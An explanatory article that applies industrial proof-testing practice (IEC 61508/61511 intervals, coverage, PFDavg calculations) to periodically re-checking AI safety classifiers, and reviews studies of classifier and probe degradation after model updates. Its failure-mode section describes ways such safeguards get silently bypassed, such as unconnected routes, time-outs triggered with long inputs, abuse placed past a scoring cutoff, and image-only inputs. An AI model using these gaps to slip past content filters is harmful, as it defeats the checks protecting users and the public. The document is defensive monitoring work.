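# Proof-test intervals and coverage for re-evaluating safety classifiers

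## What a proof test is and why a safety classifier needs one

A proof test is a periodic check for hidden faults in a protective device. Engineers in refineries, chemical plants and power stations use these tests to find and repair faults before they need the device. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sets the rules in two standards, IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511, which adapts it for the process industries. Safety classifiers, the learned models that screen an AI system's inputs and outputs and block what they classify as harmful, can also stop working without anyone noticing.

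A shutdown valve on the pipe that feeds a reactor may stand open for years, because the plant needs the flow. Its only task is to close if the pressure climbs too high. If deposits collect around the stem and the valve sticks, the flow stays normal, the control room correctly shows an open valve, and no alarm sounds. Without a test, operators would discover the fault only when the pressure climbed too high and the valve failed to close. They can find it earlier with a proof test, in which they command the valve to close while the pressure is normal and check whether it moves.

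### Hidden failures and the four SIL bands

The valve is part of a *safety instrumented function*, an automatic protective function with three parts: a sensor that measures the pressure, logic that compares the reading with a limit, and a final element that acts, in this case the valve. A *demand* is an occasion when the plant needs the function to act.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009), which adopts the 2003 first edition of IEC 61511-1 unchanged, distinguishes two ways for such a function to fail. A safe failure shuts the valve while the pressure is normal, so production stops and everyone notices. A dangerous failure, such as the valve sticking, can put the system in a "hazardous or fail-to-function state". Proof tests exist to find *dangerous undetected failures*, which are dangerous failures that no automatic check reports.

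The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates major industrial hazards in Britain. According to HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, a safety system becomes more likely over time to have an undetected dangerous failure, and so more likely not to work on demand, until someone finds and repairs the failure. The average over time of the probability that the system will not work on demand is called *PFDavg*, the average probability of failure on demand. In the simplest model, which The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024) derives, each test resets this probability to zero, and PFDavg is half the product of the failure rate and the interval between tests.

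PFDavg determines which *safety integrity level* (SIL) a function can reach. There are four levels, each ten times stricter than the one below. *Proof Testing* (Green and Bell, 2017) gives their PFDavg bands as follows.

| Level | PFDavg | Factor by which the function reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to under 0.1 | over 10, up to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to under 0.01 | over 100, up to 1,000 |
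| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to under 0.001 | over 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to under 0.0001 | over 10,000, up to 100,000 |

A SIL 1 function may therefore fail on as many as one demand in ten. At the other end, the 2003 text describes single SIL 4 functions as rare in the process industry and tells designers to avoid them where they reasonably can, because such performance is hard to maintain over the life of a plant.

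These bands suit functions that face few demands, and HSE sets the limit at one demand a year. Above that rate, engineers normally count dangerous failures per hour instead, because a fault in a function that has to act all the time does harm almost immediately instead of staying hidden.

### Diagnostics and proof tests

A *diagnostic* is an automatic check that runs continuously or nearly so, between proof tests. An electronic transmitter can report a broken wire within seconds, for instance. Such checks take little effort, but a check on the wiring does not show whether a valve that has stood still for two years will move today. Under the 2003 standard, the share of failures that an engineer credits to diagnostics must exclude any fault that only a proof test would find. The standard also lists three ways for a dangerous failure to come to light: proof testing, diagnostics, and failure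 to operate on demand, which is the only one left if the first two are neglected. Where diagnostics catch little, as is usual in systems of lower integrity, HSE calls integrity "critically dependent" on the proof-test interval.

A proof test also checks more than whether the function works. Green (2016), in *Proof testing*, gives the example of two sensors, either of which can trigger the shutdown. If one has failed, the other still closes the valve, so an engineer who checks only that the function responds will record a pass without noticing that the plant has lost its backup. A proper proof test checks each sensor separately, which reveals the failed one.

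A proof test can miss some dangerous undetected failures. The share it reveals is its *proof-test coverage*, written C, which depends heavily on how the technician does the test. Green compares two tests of a pressure transmitter. In the first, the technician uses a handheld communicator to drive the transmitter's output signal above and below the trip point, and checks the current with a calibrated meter. Green puts the coverage of this test at 50%. In the second, the technician applies real pressure with a calibration instrument and takes the same reading, which raises coverage to 99% because it also tests the part of the transmitter that senses pressure.

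Sometimes technicians cannot do the better test. HSE mentions canisters of explosion-suppression powder, which a test would destroy, components that cannot be tested while the process is running, and components whose testing would expose staff to toxic or pressurised material. Failures that the routine tests miss accumulate from one test to the next, so a plant also needs a *full review*, a rarer and deeper examination every T years that is usually assumed to find them.

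The time between two routine proof tests is the *proof-test interval*, written τ. If testing cost nothing, τ could be very short, but closing a valve on a running plant stops the flow. In Green's worked example, a single test costs about £81,200, of which £80,000 is eight hours of lost production at £10,000 an hour. Someone therefore has to decide how long τ should be, and the standards give considerable guidance on how to do so.

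### What IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 require

IEC 61508 is the parent standard. Its second edition is in force, and a third is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. IEC 61511-1 adapts IEC 61508 to plants that handle chemicals, oil, gas, paper, food and similar products. Its second edition, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), replaced the 2003 text. The set of IEC 61511 documents that IEC (2026) put on sale in February still contains this edition, with a 2017 amendment.

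The two standards define a proof test in nearly the same words. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511-1, which Green and Bell quote, defines it as a "Periodic test performed to detect dangerous hidden failures" so that a repair can restore the system to an "as new" condition, or as close to it as is practical. A test that finds a stuck valve improves the system only if the valve is then repaired.

IEC 61511 sets more detailed duties for those who run a plant. Its 2003 edition requires every safety instrumented function to have a written procedure that describes every step. The procedure must cover the correct operation of each sensor and final element, the correct action of the logic, and the alarms and indications. To work out which hidden failures to look for, engineers may use fault trees or a failure mode and effects analysis, which systematically lists the ways each part can fail and the effects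 of each failure. Green advises writing the procedure so that a technician reads "apply 8.5 bar" and doesn't have to calculate 20% above a trip point of 7.1 bar.

The test must also cover the whole system, from the sensor through the logic to the final element. Engineers can test the parts on different days, and a note in the 2003 edition allows a different test interval for the logic than for the sensors or final element. But they can't skip one part because the others passed.

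The interval comes from a calculation. Clause 16.3.1.3 of the 2003 edition reads, "The frequency of the proof tests shall be as decided using the PFDavg calculation". Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* (2019) compares this clause with its successor and finds little change. The 2016 edition allows either PFDavg or the hourly frequency of dangerous failures as the basis, and bases the calculation on the system in its real operating environment. IEC 61508 takes the same approach. An engineer starts from the SIL that the plant needs, takes the failure rates of the parts, and works out how long τ can be before PFDavg exceeds the limit for that SIL.

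Risknowlogy, a firm of safety consultants, is wary of relying too heavily on this calculation because both the model and the failure data behind it are uncertain. Manufacturers' manuals often recommend a test at least once a year, whatever the calculation gives. Risknowlogy advises following the law first, then the manual, then the calculation, and always choosing the more frequent test. That seems sensible for a valve with a manual, but it is less help to someone whose equipment has no manual and no record of failures, who then has to rely more on the calculation.

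The 2003 edition also requires staff to repair any deficiency safely and promptly, and to record who tested what, when, and in what condition they found and left it. The operator must periodically reconsider the test frequency in light of past results. Any change to the application logic requires a full proof test, unless a proper review and partial testing show that the change was made correctly. This last rule matters for safety classifiers because AI companies often replace one version of a model with another.

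Green and Bell report that HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, benchmarks a site's functional safety, including its proof testing, against IEC 61511 and IEC 61508.

### The safety classifier and its two errors

A *safety classifier* is a learned model that judges the inputs or outputs of a system and blocks or flags those it classifies as harmful. In a chat service built on a language model, an input classifier can check the user's request before the model receives it. An output classifier can check the model's answer before the user sees it, so that the service can withhold the answer or cut it off partway. A service may want both, since an innocent-looking request can draw out a harmful answer. Either classifier typically produces a score, and the software around it blocks the item if the score passes a threshold. The comparison with the valve's function is rough but usable: some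 code delivers the text, the score and threshold determine what happens to it, and the block is the final element.

A classifier makes two kinds of error. A *miss* is a harmful item that it lets through, and a *false alarm* is a harmless item that it blocks. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful items that get through, and *recall* is one minus the miss rate. A classifier that stops 950 of 1,000 harmful items has a miss rate of 5% and a recall of 95%. Raising the threshold for blocking an item reduces false alarms but adds misses.

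A false alarm is like a valve that shuts for no reason. It gets noticed because a user with an innocent question is refused and may well complain. A miss is like a valve that stays open when it should shut. But even a classifier in good order misses some items, so a fault is proved by a rise in the miss rate, not by a single miss.

### Why misses do not show in operation

When a classifier misses a harmful item, the service records a low score and a pass, just as it does for a harmless item. The system can't flag the miss, because it would have blocked the item if it had detected the harm. The sender got what they wanted and has no reason to report the error.

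The block rate, the share of all items that the service blocks, is unlikely to reveal that a classifier has begun to miss more harmful items. In an example with invented but reasonable figures, a service handles a million items a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. The classifier misses 5% of the harmful items and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. Each day it blocks 950 harmful items and 4,995 harmless ones, 5,945 in all, for a block rate of 0.59%.

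If the miss rate jumps to 50%, the classifier blocks 500 harmful items and the same 4,995 harmless ones, and the block rate falls to 0.55%. This is a severe loss of protection, but on the operator's chart it looks like ordinary daily variation. If the false-alarm rate also rose from 0.5% to 0.545%, the chart would show no change.

The problem gets worse if people discover a phrasing that the classifier does not catch. Suppose they send 1,000 extra harmful items a day in that phrasing and every one passes. The classifier still blocks 5,945 items, now out of 1,001,000, so the block rate is still 0.59%. But it has missed 1,050 of 2,000 harmful items, a miss rate of 52.5%.

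Reading the passed traffic is also a slow way to find misses. At the original miss rate, the roughly 994,000 items passed each day include 50 misses, or about one in 20,000. A reviewer who read 1,000 randomly chosen passed items a day would find a miss roughly once every three weeks.

Unlike a plant's operator, a classifier's operator usually doesn't find out when the safeguard fails on demand. A valve's failure on demand is obvious, though the consequences can be terrible. A harmful answer does its damage elsewhere, perhaps months later, and often nobody will trace that damage back to the item the classifier missed. Some misses do surface through user reports, journalists or police inquiries, but these reveal single cases and don't provide a miss rate.

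The remaining option is deliberate testing. The closest equivalent to shutting the valve as a test is an *end-to-end test*, in which the operator sends a known harmful item through the live system and checks whether the system blocks it. Plant engineers leave long intervals between tests because testing stops production, but an end-to-end test doesn't, so that reason hardly applies here.

Proof testing for safety classifiers is an analogy, and neither IEC 61508 nor IEC 61511 requires it. The closest either comes is a draft of the third edition of IEC 61508's vocabulary, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), which defines artificial intelligence as a class of software technology but, because it only introduces definitions, creates no duty to test. Hidden misses are enough reason to test a classifier, whatever a standard requires.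 It is much less certain that engineers' calculations of intervals and coverage also apply, because they assume that parts fail at a steady rate and that demands are rare, while a classifier faces demands all day, some of them from people looking for its weaknesses.

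## Calculating what interval and coverage do to reliability

IEC 61511 leaves the test interval to a calculation. The calculation starts with λ, the rate at which a component, such as the shutdown valve, develops dangerous undetected failures. If λ is 0.01 per year, about one in a hundred such valves fails this way each year without anyone noticing. The plant tests each valve once a year, so the test interval, τ, is one year.

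### One component and a perfect test

If λ is constant, the probability that the valve has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt). For small values this is very nearly λt, the approximation that Green and Bell use. The probability therefore climbs in an almost straight line, from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next. PFDavg is the average height of that line, which is half its final height:

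PFDavg ≈ (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2

For the valve this gives 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005, which is within SIL 2.

The same result follows from counting downtime. The chance that the valve fails between two tests is about λτ. The failure is equally likely to come early or late, so on average it happens halfway between the tests and the valve stays dead for the remaining τ/2. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, therefore also interpret PFDavg as the average fraction of time the function is down. A PFDavg of 0.005 is an average of 44 hours of downtime a year. In about 99 years out of 100 the valve is never down, and in the remaining year it is down for about six months.

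Because failures are so rare, a long run of passed tests on a single component is weak evidence that the failure rate (λ) used in the calculation is right. Lundteigen and Rausand find that a component with a λ of 2 in a million per hour passes, on average, about 56 yearly tests before one reveals a failure. A plant with 25 such components would find a failure about every second year.

The probability of failure follows a sawtooth pattern, rising steadily between tests and dropping to zero at each one. The peak is twice the average, so a valve with an average failure probability of 0.5% has a 1% chance of being dead on the day before a test. Doubling τ doubles both the peak and the average. In Green and Bell's example, a function with a total λ of 1.6 in a million per hour has a PFDavg of 0.007 with yearly tests, which is SIL 2, and 0.014 with tests every two years, which is SIL 1. With tests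 every ten years, the PFDavg is 0.07, five times higher than with tests every two years, but the function is still SIL 1.

The formula λτ/2 depends on several assumptions, and some are safer than others.

The safest assumption is that λτ is small. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (Brissaud and Oliveira, 2015) sets the limit at 0.1. At that limit the formula gives 0.05 and the exact average is 0.048, so the formula errs slightly on the cautious side.

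The formula also leaves out repair time. If the plant keeps running while staff repair the valve, the repair adds λ times its average length. Repairs usually take hours, so this adds little, but Lundteigen and Rausand describe a subsea well safety valve that takes a month to repair because the operator has to hire a rig. With a λ of 8 per million hours and a test every six months, hidden failures contribute about 0.018 and the month-long repair adds another 0.006.

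A constant λ is harder to defend. The 61508 Association warns that site conditions can commonly put the true rate a factor of three above or below the norm. The example valve's PFDavg could then be anywhere from 0.0017 to 0.015, a range that crosses the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 1. William Mostia, an engineer writing in Control Global's *SIS* (2018), points out that blocked pipes, corrosion and sticking valves depend on time and on the process, so a constant random failure rate doesn't describe them well.

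Finally, the test has to be perfect. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's companion slides, *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, a perfect test reproduces the conditions of a real demand, reveals every hidden failure, introduces no new ones, and leads to a repair that makes the component as good as new. They call these assumptions unrealistic but sometimes "realistic enough". In *PFD Calculation Considering Imperfect Proof Tests* (2016), Gabriel, Hildebrandt and Menck, who all worked for chemical or instrument companies, consider the assumption of a perfect test "overly optimistic" for many applications.

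### When the test misses some failures

Suppose, then, that the test reveals only a share C of the hidden failures. Rausand and Lundteigen split the failure rate accordingly. Failures that the test can find arise at the rate Cλ, and failures that it can't find arise at the rate (1 − C)λ. The valve now behaves like two components, either of which can disable it. The yearly test checks one of them, and the other has to wait for the full review every T years. Each contributes half its failure rate times its own interval:

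PFDavg ≈ C·λ·τ/2 + (1 − C)·λ·T/2

The part before the plus sign, the *found part*, applies the old formula to the failures that the test reveals, which last τ/2 on average. The part after it, the *missed part*, covers the failures that the test misses, which last T/2 on average. Mostia compares this to a reliability clock. The proof test resets the clock for the failures it can find, while the clock for the others keeps running until someone replaces or rebuilds the device. The 61508 Association notes that the mathematics is the same whether the full review is a thorough test, a refurbishment or a new valve.

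T is usually much longer than τ. According to Gabriel and colleagues, process plants typically run their regular tests every one to three years, or up to every five years in petrochemicals, and a reasonable value for T is 15 to 20 years. In the worst case, T is the life of the plant, about 30 to 40 years.

Suppose the yearly test has 90% coverage, with a full review after 15 years. The hidden failures that the test finds contribute 0.9 × 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.0045 to PFDavg, and those it misses contribute 0.1 × 0.01 × 15 / 2 = 0.0075. The total is 0.012, more than double the PFDavg with a test that finds every failure, which moves the valve from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

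The sawtooth curve shows how this happens. After the first test, the probability of failure drops to 0.001 instead of zero, because the valve may have a failure that the test can't reveal. It drops to 0.002 after the second test and to 0.014 after the fourteenth. Between tests, the probability rises by nearly the same amount as before, but each rise starts from a higher point than the last. The average probability for each year therefore grows from 0.005 in year one to 0.019 in year fifteen. With no change to the valve or its test, the valve meets SIL 2 for its first five years and misses it for the next ten.

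An engineer who wants SIL 2 back can test more often, test better or bring the full review forward.

| Coverage C | Test interval τ | Full review T | Found part | Missed part | PFDavg | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 year | not needed | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 | SIL 2 |
| 90% | 1 year | 15 years | 0.0045 | 0.0075 | 0.012 | SIL 1 |
| 90% | 6 months | 15 years | 0.00225 | 0.0075 | 0.00975 | SIL 2 |
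| 90% | 1 month | 15 years | 0.0004 | 0.0075 | 0.0079 | SIL 2 |
| 95% | 1 year | 15 years | 0.00475 | 0.00375 | 0.0085 | SIL 2 |
| 90% | 1 year | 10 years | 0.0045 | 0.005 | 0.0095 | SIL 2 |

Testing twice a year only just gets the valve back into SIL 2. Testing once a year with 95% coverage gives a lower PFDavg. To match that result at 90% coverage, the plant would have to test every 81 days. The term for failures the test misses doesn't depend on τ, so no test frequency can bring PFDavg below 0.0075 while C stays at 90% and T at 15 years.

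Very frequent tests can reduce reliability. If the valve can't respond during a test and the plant keeps running, Lundteigen and Rausand add the length of the test divided by τ. An eight-hour test adds about 0.0009 if done once a year and 0.011 if done every month. The monthly figure is larger than any reduction the monthly schedule in the table could achieve.

Mostia derives that the missed part is the larger of the two when T/τ exceeds C/(1 − C). The valve's ratio of 15 is above this threshold at 90% coverage, where it is 9, but below it at 95%, where it is 19. Below the threshold the interval contributes more, and above it the engineer has more to gain from improving the test or shortening T.

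Merten (2025), in *Safety*, states that a weak test run more often doesn't bring the same benefit as a strong test run less often. In the table, however, monthly tests at 90% coverage give a slightly lower PFDavg than yearly tests at 95%, though this takes twelve times as many tests. Merten's rule always holds when the target is below the floor. The article's own example is miscalculated. For a λ of 2 in a million per hour, yearly tests and a 15-year life, it gives a PFDavg of 0.0104 (SIL 1) at 55% coverage and 0.00206 (SIL 2) at 95%. The article's formula actually yields about 0.064 and 0.015. The higher coverage still reduces PFDavg about fourfold, but both values are in SIL 1.

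The formula is accurate within its limits. Brissaud and Oliveira compared a fuller version of it with three more elaborate methods, one of which simulated 100 million histories of each system. For a single component with 90% coverage, tests every six months and an eight-year horizon, the formula gave 0.00746 and the simulation 0.00741. In a harsher case, where the rate of missed failures times the horizon was 0.21, about twice the permitted 0.1, the formula gave 0.138 and the simulation 0.124. The formula erred on the high side in every case they tried. These errors are far smaller than the uncertainty in λ and C. Mostia says the value of C is commonly an educated guess.

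### Why better diagnostics can lower coverage

Coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the proof test finds among those that automatic diagnostics miss, so it is not an overall grade for the test or the product. Brissaud and Oliveira first remove the dangerous failures that diagnostics detect, then divide the rest into those the proof test finds and those it misses.

Goble, an engineer at the safety firm exida, uses a hypothetical product to show how misleading the coverage percentage can be. The product develops dangerous failures at a rate of 100 FIT (failures per billion hours). Its poor diagnostics detect 10 of the 100 FIT, leaving 90 undetected. A proof test with 80% coverage finds 72 of those 90, so 18 FIT remain undetected.

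A similar product has good diagnostics that catch 90 of the 100 FIT, leaving 10 hidden. The same proof test can find 72 of the 100, but the diagnostics have already caught 70 of those. The test therefore finds only 2 of the remaining 10, so its coverage is 20%. Yet both checks together miss only 8 FIT, less than half as many as before.

With yearly tests and a full review after 15 years, the product with 80% coverage has a PFDavg of about 0.0015, and the one with 20% coverage has a PFDavg of about 0.0005. The second product is three times as reliable despite its lower coverage, and it reaches SIL 3 instead of SIL 2. A value of C is therefore of little use without the corresponding λ, and an engineer who improves the diagnostics has to recalculate both. Keeping the old 80% for the second product would give an undiscovered failure rate of 2 FIT instead of the actual 8.

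### Partial tests and when to run them

Engineers sometimes choose an incomplete test on purpose, even when they could run a better one. Rausand and Lundteigen define a *partial test* as one that checks for some kinds of failure and leaves others for later, usually so that production can continue. The standard example is partial stroke testing, which moves a shutdown valve through the first 15% or 20% of its travel and back. This shows whether the valve is stuck without disturbing the flow. A *full test* closes the valve completely, which often requires a shutdown and restart that carry their own risks.

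Partial tests use the same mathematics as imperfect tests. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* calculates their effect for a valve with invented failure rates. A partial stroke test reveals two kinds of failure, a solenoid that doesn't vent and a valve that sticks open, which together have a rate of 0.009 a year. It doesn't reveal incomplete closure or other unknown failures, which have a rate of 0.007 a year. The plant shuts down for a full test only every four years. Without partial tests PFDavg is 0.032, and with a partial test every three months it falls to 0.015. Even with a partial test every hour it could not fall below 0.014, because the failures that only a full test reveals could still go undetected for up to four years.

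According to Rausand and Lundteigen, operators can use that gain in two ways. They can keep the full tests as they are and have a safer valve, or space them further apart and have an equally safe valve for less money. Mostia calls using partial tests to make up for low coverage "bad engineering practice", since the plant only checks more often for failures it could already find. His criticism is fair where the regular test misses some failures. It applies less to HSE's valve, where the four-yearly test finds every failure and the partial tests find a sticking valve sooner. Many plants have both problems, and Gabriel and colleagues provide formulas for three layers of testing (partial, regular and full), each with its own interval and share of the failures.

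HSE adds a rule of thumb that demands should be much rarer than tests. Otherwise, a real emergency is likely to come before the test that would have found the fault. For a valve with partial tests, the relevant test is the full one every four years, not the quarterly partial one. Mostia gives the extreme case of a device with a demand every ten years on average and a mission time of 20 years, which will probably face two emergencies before anyone looks for the failures its proof test misses.

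Most plants space their partial tests evenly. In *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests*, Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer (2010) asked whether even spacing is best. They studied a fire-prevention system that keeps the oxygen in a room low enough to stop a fire but high enough for people to breathe. Six transmitters measure the oxygen, and the system works as long as any two of them do. Technicians test all six fully once a year and partially every three months, and a partial test finds 42% of the failures.

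With no partial tests, PFDavg is 0.0103. Three evenly spaced partial tests reduce it to 0.00206. Using a computer to optimize the dates of those three tests reduced PFDavg by about another 10%, to 0.00187, and reduced the highest probability of failure during the year by more than 25%. The best dates were 4.8, 7.8 and 10.1 months after the full test, with the gaps shrinking as the year went on. Changing the dates adds no cost if a test costs the same on any date.

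Testing later helps more here because the system is redundant. Failures that partial tests miss accumulate through the year, and the system fails only when five of its six transmitters have failed, so nearly all the danger falls in the final months. Testing later doesn't help a single component, because its unavailability from failures that partial tests can detect depends on the sum of the squares of the gaps between tests, which is smallest when the gaps are equal. Brissaud and colleagues assume that the six transmitters fail independently, and their result depends heavily on that assumption.

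### Redundant components and shared causes

Redundancy appears to offer an easy solution to all these difficulties. If the plant installs two valves in series on the same pipe, either of which can stop the flow, protection is lost only when both have failed. The probability that both have failed at time t after a perfect test is (λt)², and its average over the interval is (λτ)²/3. With the usual λ of 0.01 and yearly tests, PFDavg falls from 0.005 to 0.000033.

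Multiplying one valve's PFDavg of 0.005 by itself gives 0.000025, but the PFDavg for the pair is 4/3 of that, or about 0.000033. The 61508 Association explains that this is because technicians test both valves on the same day, so the chance of an undetected failure peaks in both at the same time. Testing the valves six months apart lowers the factor to 5/6 and the PFDavg to 0.000021.

Such figures are too optimistic, because one event can disable both valves. Dirty fluid may clog them, or a technician may reassemble both incorrectly. Engineers usually assume that a fraction β of failures disables every copy at once, and they model those failures as one extra component with no backup, which adds βλτ/2 to PFDavg. With β at 10%, this term is 0.0005 for the two valves, about eighteen times the contribution from independent failures. The second valve therefore improves PFDavg about tenfold, rather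 than the 150-fold expected if all failures were independent. In Lundteigen and Rausand's example of a group of three components, two of which must work, shared causes account for about 87% of PFDavg.

If just 5% of the six oxygen transmitters' failures had a shared cause, those failures alone would add about 0.009 to PFDavg, more than four times the 0.00206 that Brissaud and colleagues calculated for evenly spaced tests. The 0.0002 saved by choosing better test dates would be negligible by comparison.

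A proof test can miss a shared failure as easily as any other, so Rausand and Lundteigen's formula for a redundant pair also splits the shared failures by coverage, into βCλτ/2 and β(1 − C)λT/2. For the two valves, with β at 10%, a coverage of 90% and a full review after 15 years, PFDavg comes to about 0.0014, which is SIL 2 rather than the SIL 3 that perfect tests would have given. More than half of this, 0.00075, comes from shared failures that the yearly test misses. Under this model, a third valve of the same kind would not reduce that part.

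## Ways a safety classifier can stop working without showing it

Proof-test coverage is a share, so it means nothing until someone lists the failures it is a share of. For HSE's example valve, the partial stroke test reveals failures with a rate of 0.009 a year out of a total of 0.016, so its coverage is 56%. In general, if failure i arises at rate λᵢ and the test reveals a share cᵢ of its occurrences, then

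C = Σ cᵢλᵢ / Σ λᵢ

The operator of a safety classifier rarely has failure rates to put into this formula, but can list the ways the classifier could fail unnoticed. The list below is surely incomplete; even HSE's list for a simple valve needed an entry for unknown failures.

| Failure | Example | Onset | Signal it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone switches the classifier off, or a route bypasses it | A new phone app sends requests straight to the model | Sudden | Requests in the log without verdicts |
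| The classifier times out and traffic passes | At busy hours the software treats a missing verdict as a pass | Sudden, often on and off | Error messages, if anyone counts them |
| A threshold or other setting changes | A team raises the threshold for one product and the change reaches all of them | Sudden | An entry in the settings history, and usually a lower block rate |
| The company updates the model whose internal representations the classifier reads | The company retrains its chat model and keeps the old classifier | Sudden | Often a jump or drop in the block rate, while confidence can stay high |
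| A vendor changes a hosted classifier | The vendor retrains the model and keeps its name | Sudden | New scores for old items, if anyone scores them again |
| New kinds of harmful content appear | Users adopt a code word that the classifier never saw in training | Gradual, or sudden when a trick spreads | None in the classifier's own records |
| The written policy changes and the labels no longer match it | The company bans a kind of advice that it used to allow | Sudden | None in the traffic, only a new date on the policy |

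### Faults in the software around the classifier

A chat service may offer the same model through a website, a phone app, an API and overnight batch jobs, and engineers have to connect the classifier to each one. If they forget one, the classifier still works normally on everything it receives, but traffic on the forgotten route goes unchecked. One such gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters lasted eleven months. To notice a gap like this, someone has to compare the number of requests on each route with the number of classifier verdicts.

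Counting verdicts doesn't reveal when a classifier has scored only part of an item. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective API, a free toxicity-rating service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scored only the first 501 characters of a text. A long comment with abuse at the end could therefore receive a normal-looking low score, and the published documentation didn't mention the limit.

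OpenAI's guide to its moderation models describes a similar gap. The main model accepts text and images, but several categories, including harassment and hate, work only on text. An image without accompanying text scores 0 in those categories, so a screenshot of a hateful message would score 0 for hate. The response lists the types of input behind each score, and software could use that list to tell whether a 0 means the input was assessed for that category or was not.

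The effect of a time-out depends on what the surrounding software does when no verdict arrives. OpenAI can return moderation scores together with a generated answer. The model generates the answer regardless of moderation, and if the moderation step can't finish, the response contains an error in place of the scores. OpenAI's sample code stops at such an error, but a shorter version that withholds an answer only when the flag is true would let everything through during an outage. Blocking every answer that lacks a verdict avoids this but turns every classifier outage into a service outage, which can tempt developers to let the traffic through.

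In the earlier example of a service with 1,000 harmful items a day and a miss rate of 5%, time-outs on 2% of calls would raise the miss rate to 6.9%. That average probably understates the problem, because if long inputs cause time-outs, anyone who discovers this can trigger one deliberately.

Changes to a threshold are easier to see. A team may raise the threshold for a good reason, such as complaints from doctors about refused questions. Raising it reduces false alarms, which make up most of what a classifier blocks where harmful items are rare, so the block rate drops too. The block rate hardly moved in the earlier example because that example held the false-alarm rate steady.

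### Updates to the model that a classifier reads

Some safety classifiers take as input the numbers that a language model computes as it processes a text, rather than the text itself. This requires little extra compute because the model has already done the work. A list of such numbers that represents a whole text is an *embedding*. If the list has 896 numbers, each text is a point in 896-dimensional space, and a simple classifier separates harmful texts from harmless ones with a flat boundary. Updating the language model moves the points without moving the boundary.

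Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such a movement. They took 10,000 comments, half of them toxic, from Civil Comments, a public collection of about 1.8 million news-site comments that people rated for toxicity. They computed embeddings with two small Qwen models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, and scaled each embedding to length 1. They trained a logistic regression on 70% of the comments. This kind of classifier draws a flat boundary and converts a point's distance from it into a probability. They then froze the classifier and disturbed the test comments' embeddings by increasing amounts to imitate updates to the embedding model.

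Their main measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing scores 50%. Without noise, the classifiers scored 85% to 90%. Noise with a magnitude σ below 0.01 lowered the score only slightly, but ROC-AUC was 49.75% at σ = 0.028 and stayed near 50% as the noise grew.

Average confidence, the probability that the classifier assigns to its own verdict, fell much less, from 0.85 to 0.73, or 14%. Of the errors, 72% had confidence above 0.8. When the classifier was 90% confident, it was right 56% of the time. Sahoo and colleagues explain that the noise moves points across the boundary without bringing them closer to it, and the classifier gives high confidence to points far from the boundary on either side. An operator who watched only average confidence would see a modest drop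 and could easily leave a useless classifier in service.

How much this says about real updates depends on the size of the noise, which is far larger than the paper suggests. The abstract equates a σ of 0.02 with a turn of about 1 degree. By the paper's own formula, however, Gaussian noise adds a random amount with standard deviation σ to each of the 896 coordinates. The length of the whole disturbance is then

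0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6

The embedding has length 1. In so many dimensions, a random disturbance is nearly perpendicular to the embedding, so a disturbance of length 0.6 turns it by the arctangent of 0.6, about 31 degrees. A turn of 1 degree corresponds to a σ of about 0.0006, well inside the range where Sahoo and colleagues found little damage. The steep fall they report between σ = 0.01 and σ = 0.02 corresponds to turns of about 17 to 31 degrees.

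The paper also tests adding one fixed vector to every embedding, and here a σ of 0.02 does mean about 1 degree. But this shift changes all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount, which barely affects their order and therefore the ROC-AUC. The paper reports that ROC-AUC falls to between 46% and 52% for every kind of disturbance at its largest magnitude, which is hard to reconcile with the formula for a fixed shift.

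The paper also has weak support for its claim that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes toxic content harder to separate. The tuned model had 4 billion parameters and the untuned one had 0.6 billion, so the difference could come from size. Sahoo and colleagues do warn that their noise may not resemble real updates, and they list the size of drift in production first among the unknowns. Their use of logistic regression is a less serious limitation, since deployed classifiers of this type are often just as simple.

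In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, on two open models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and requests that call for refusal. Duan then applied twelve kinds of real update to the models without changing the probes. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory, lowered ROC-AUC by 5 points or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, did so in 43% to 54% of cases, and in about one in seven cases it pushed ROC-AUC below 70%, which Duan counts as unusable.

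These losses are serious but far from a general collapse to chance. The median loss after fine-tuning was between 4 and 6 points. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of what the frozen probes had lost, so the models still represented the distinction, but in a different place.

ROC-AUC measures how well a classifier ranks items, regardless of the threshold. If an update raises or lowers every score by the same amount, ROC-AUC stays the same, but the number of blocked items can change enormously.

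Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how often this happens. They set the threshold of each probe to flag 1% of harmless prompts, froze it, and replaced the underlying model with a later public version. In their 18 main comparisons, which cover 16 updates, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, for a Mistral model. ROC-AUC moved by less than 0.6 points in every comparison. Duan's losses may be larger because Duan used the last token of each prompt and six fixed layers, while Shire and Kim averaged over tokens and chose the layer where the probe worked best.

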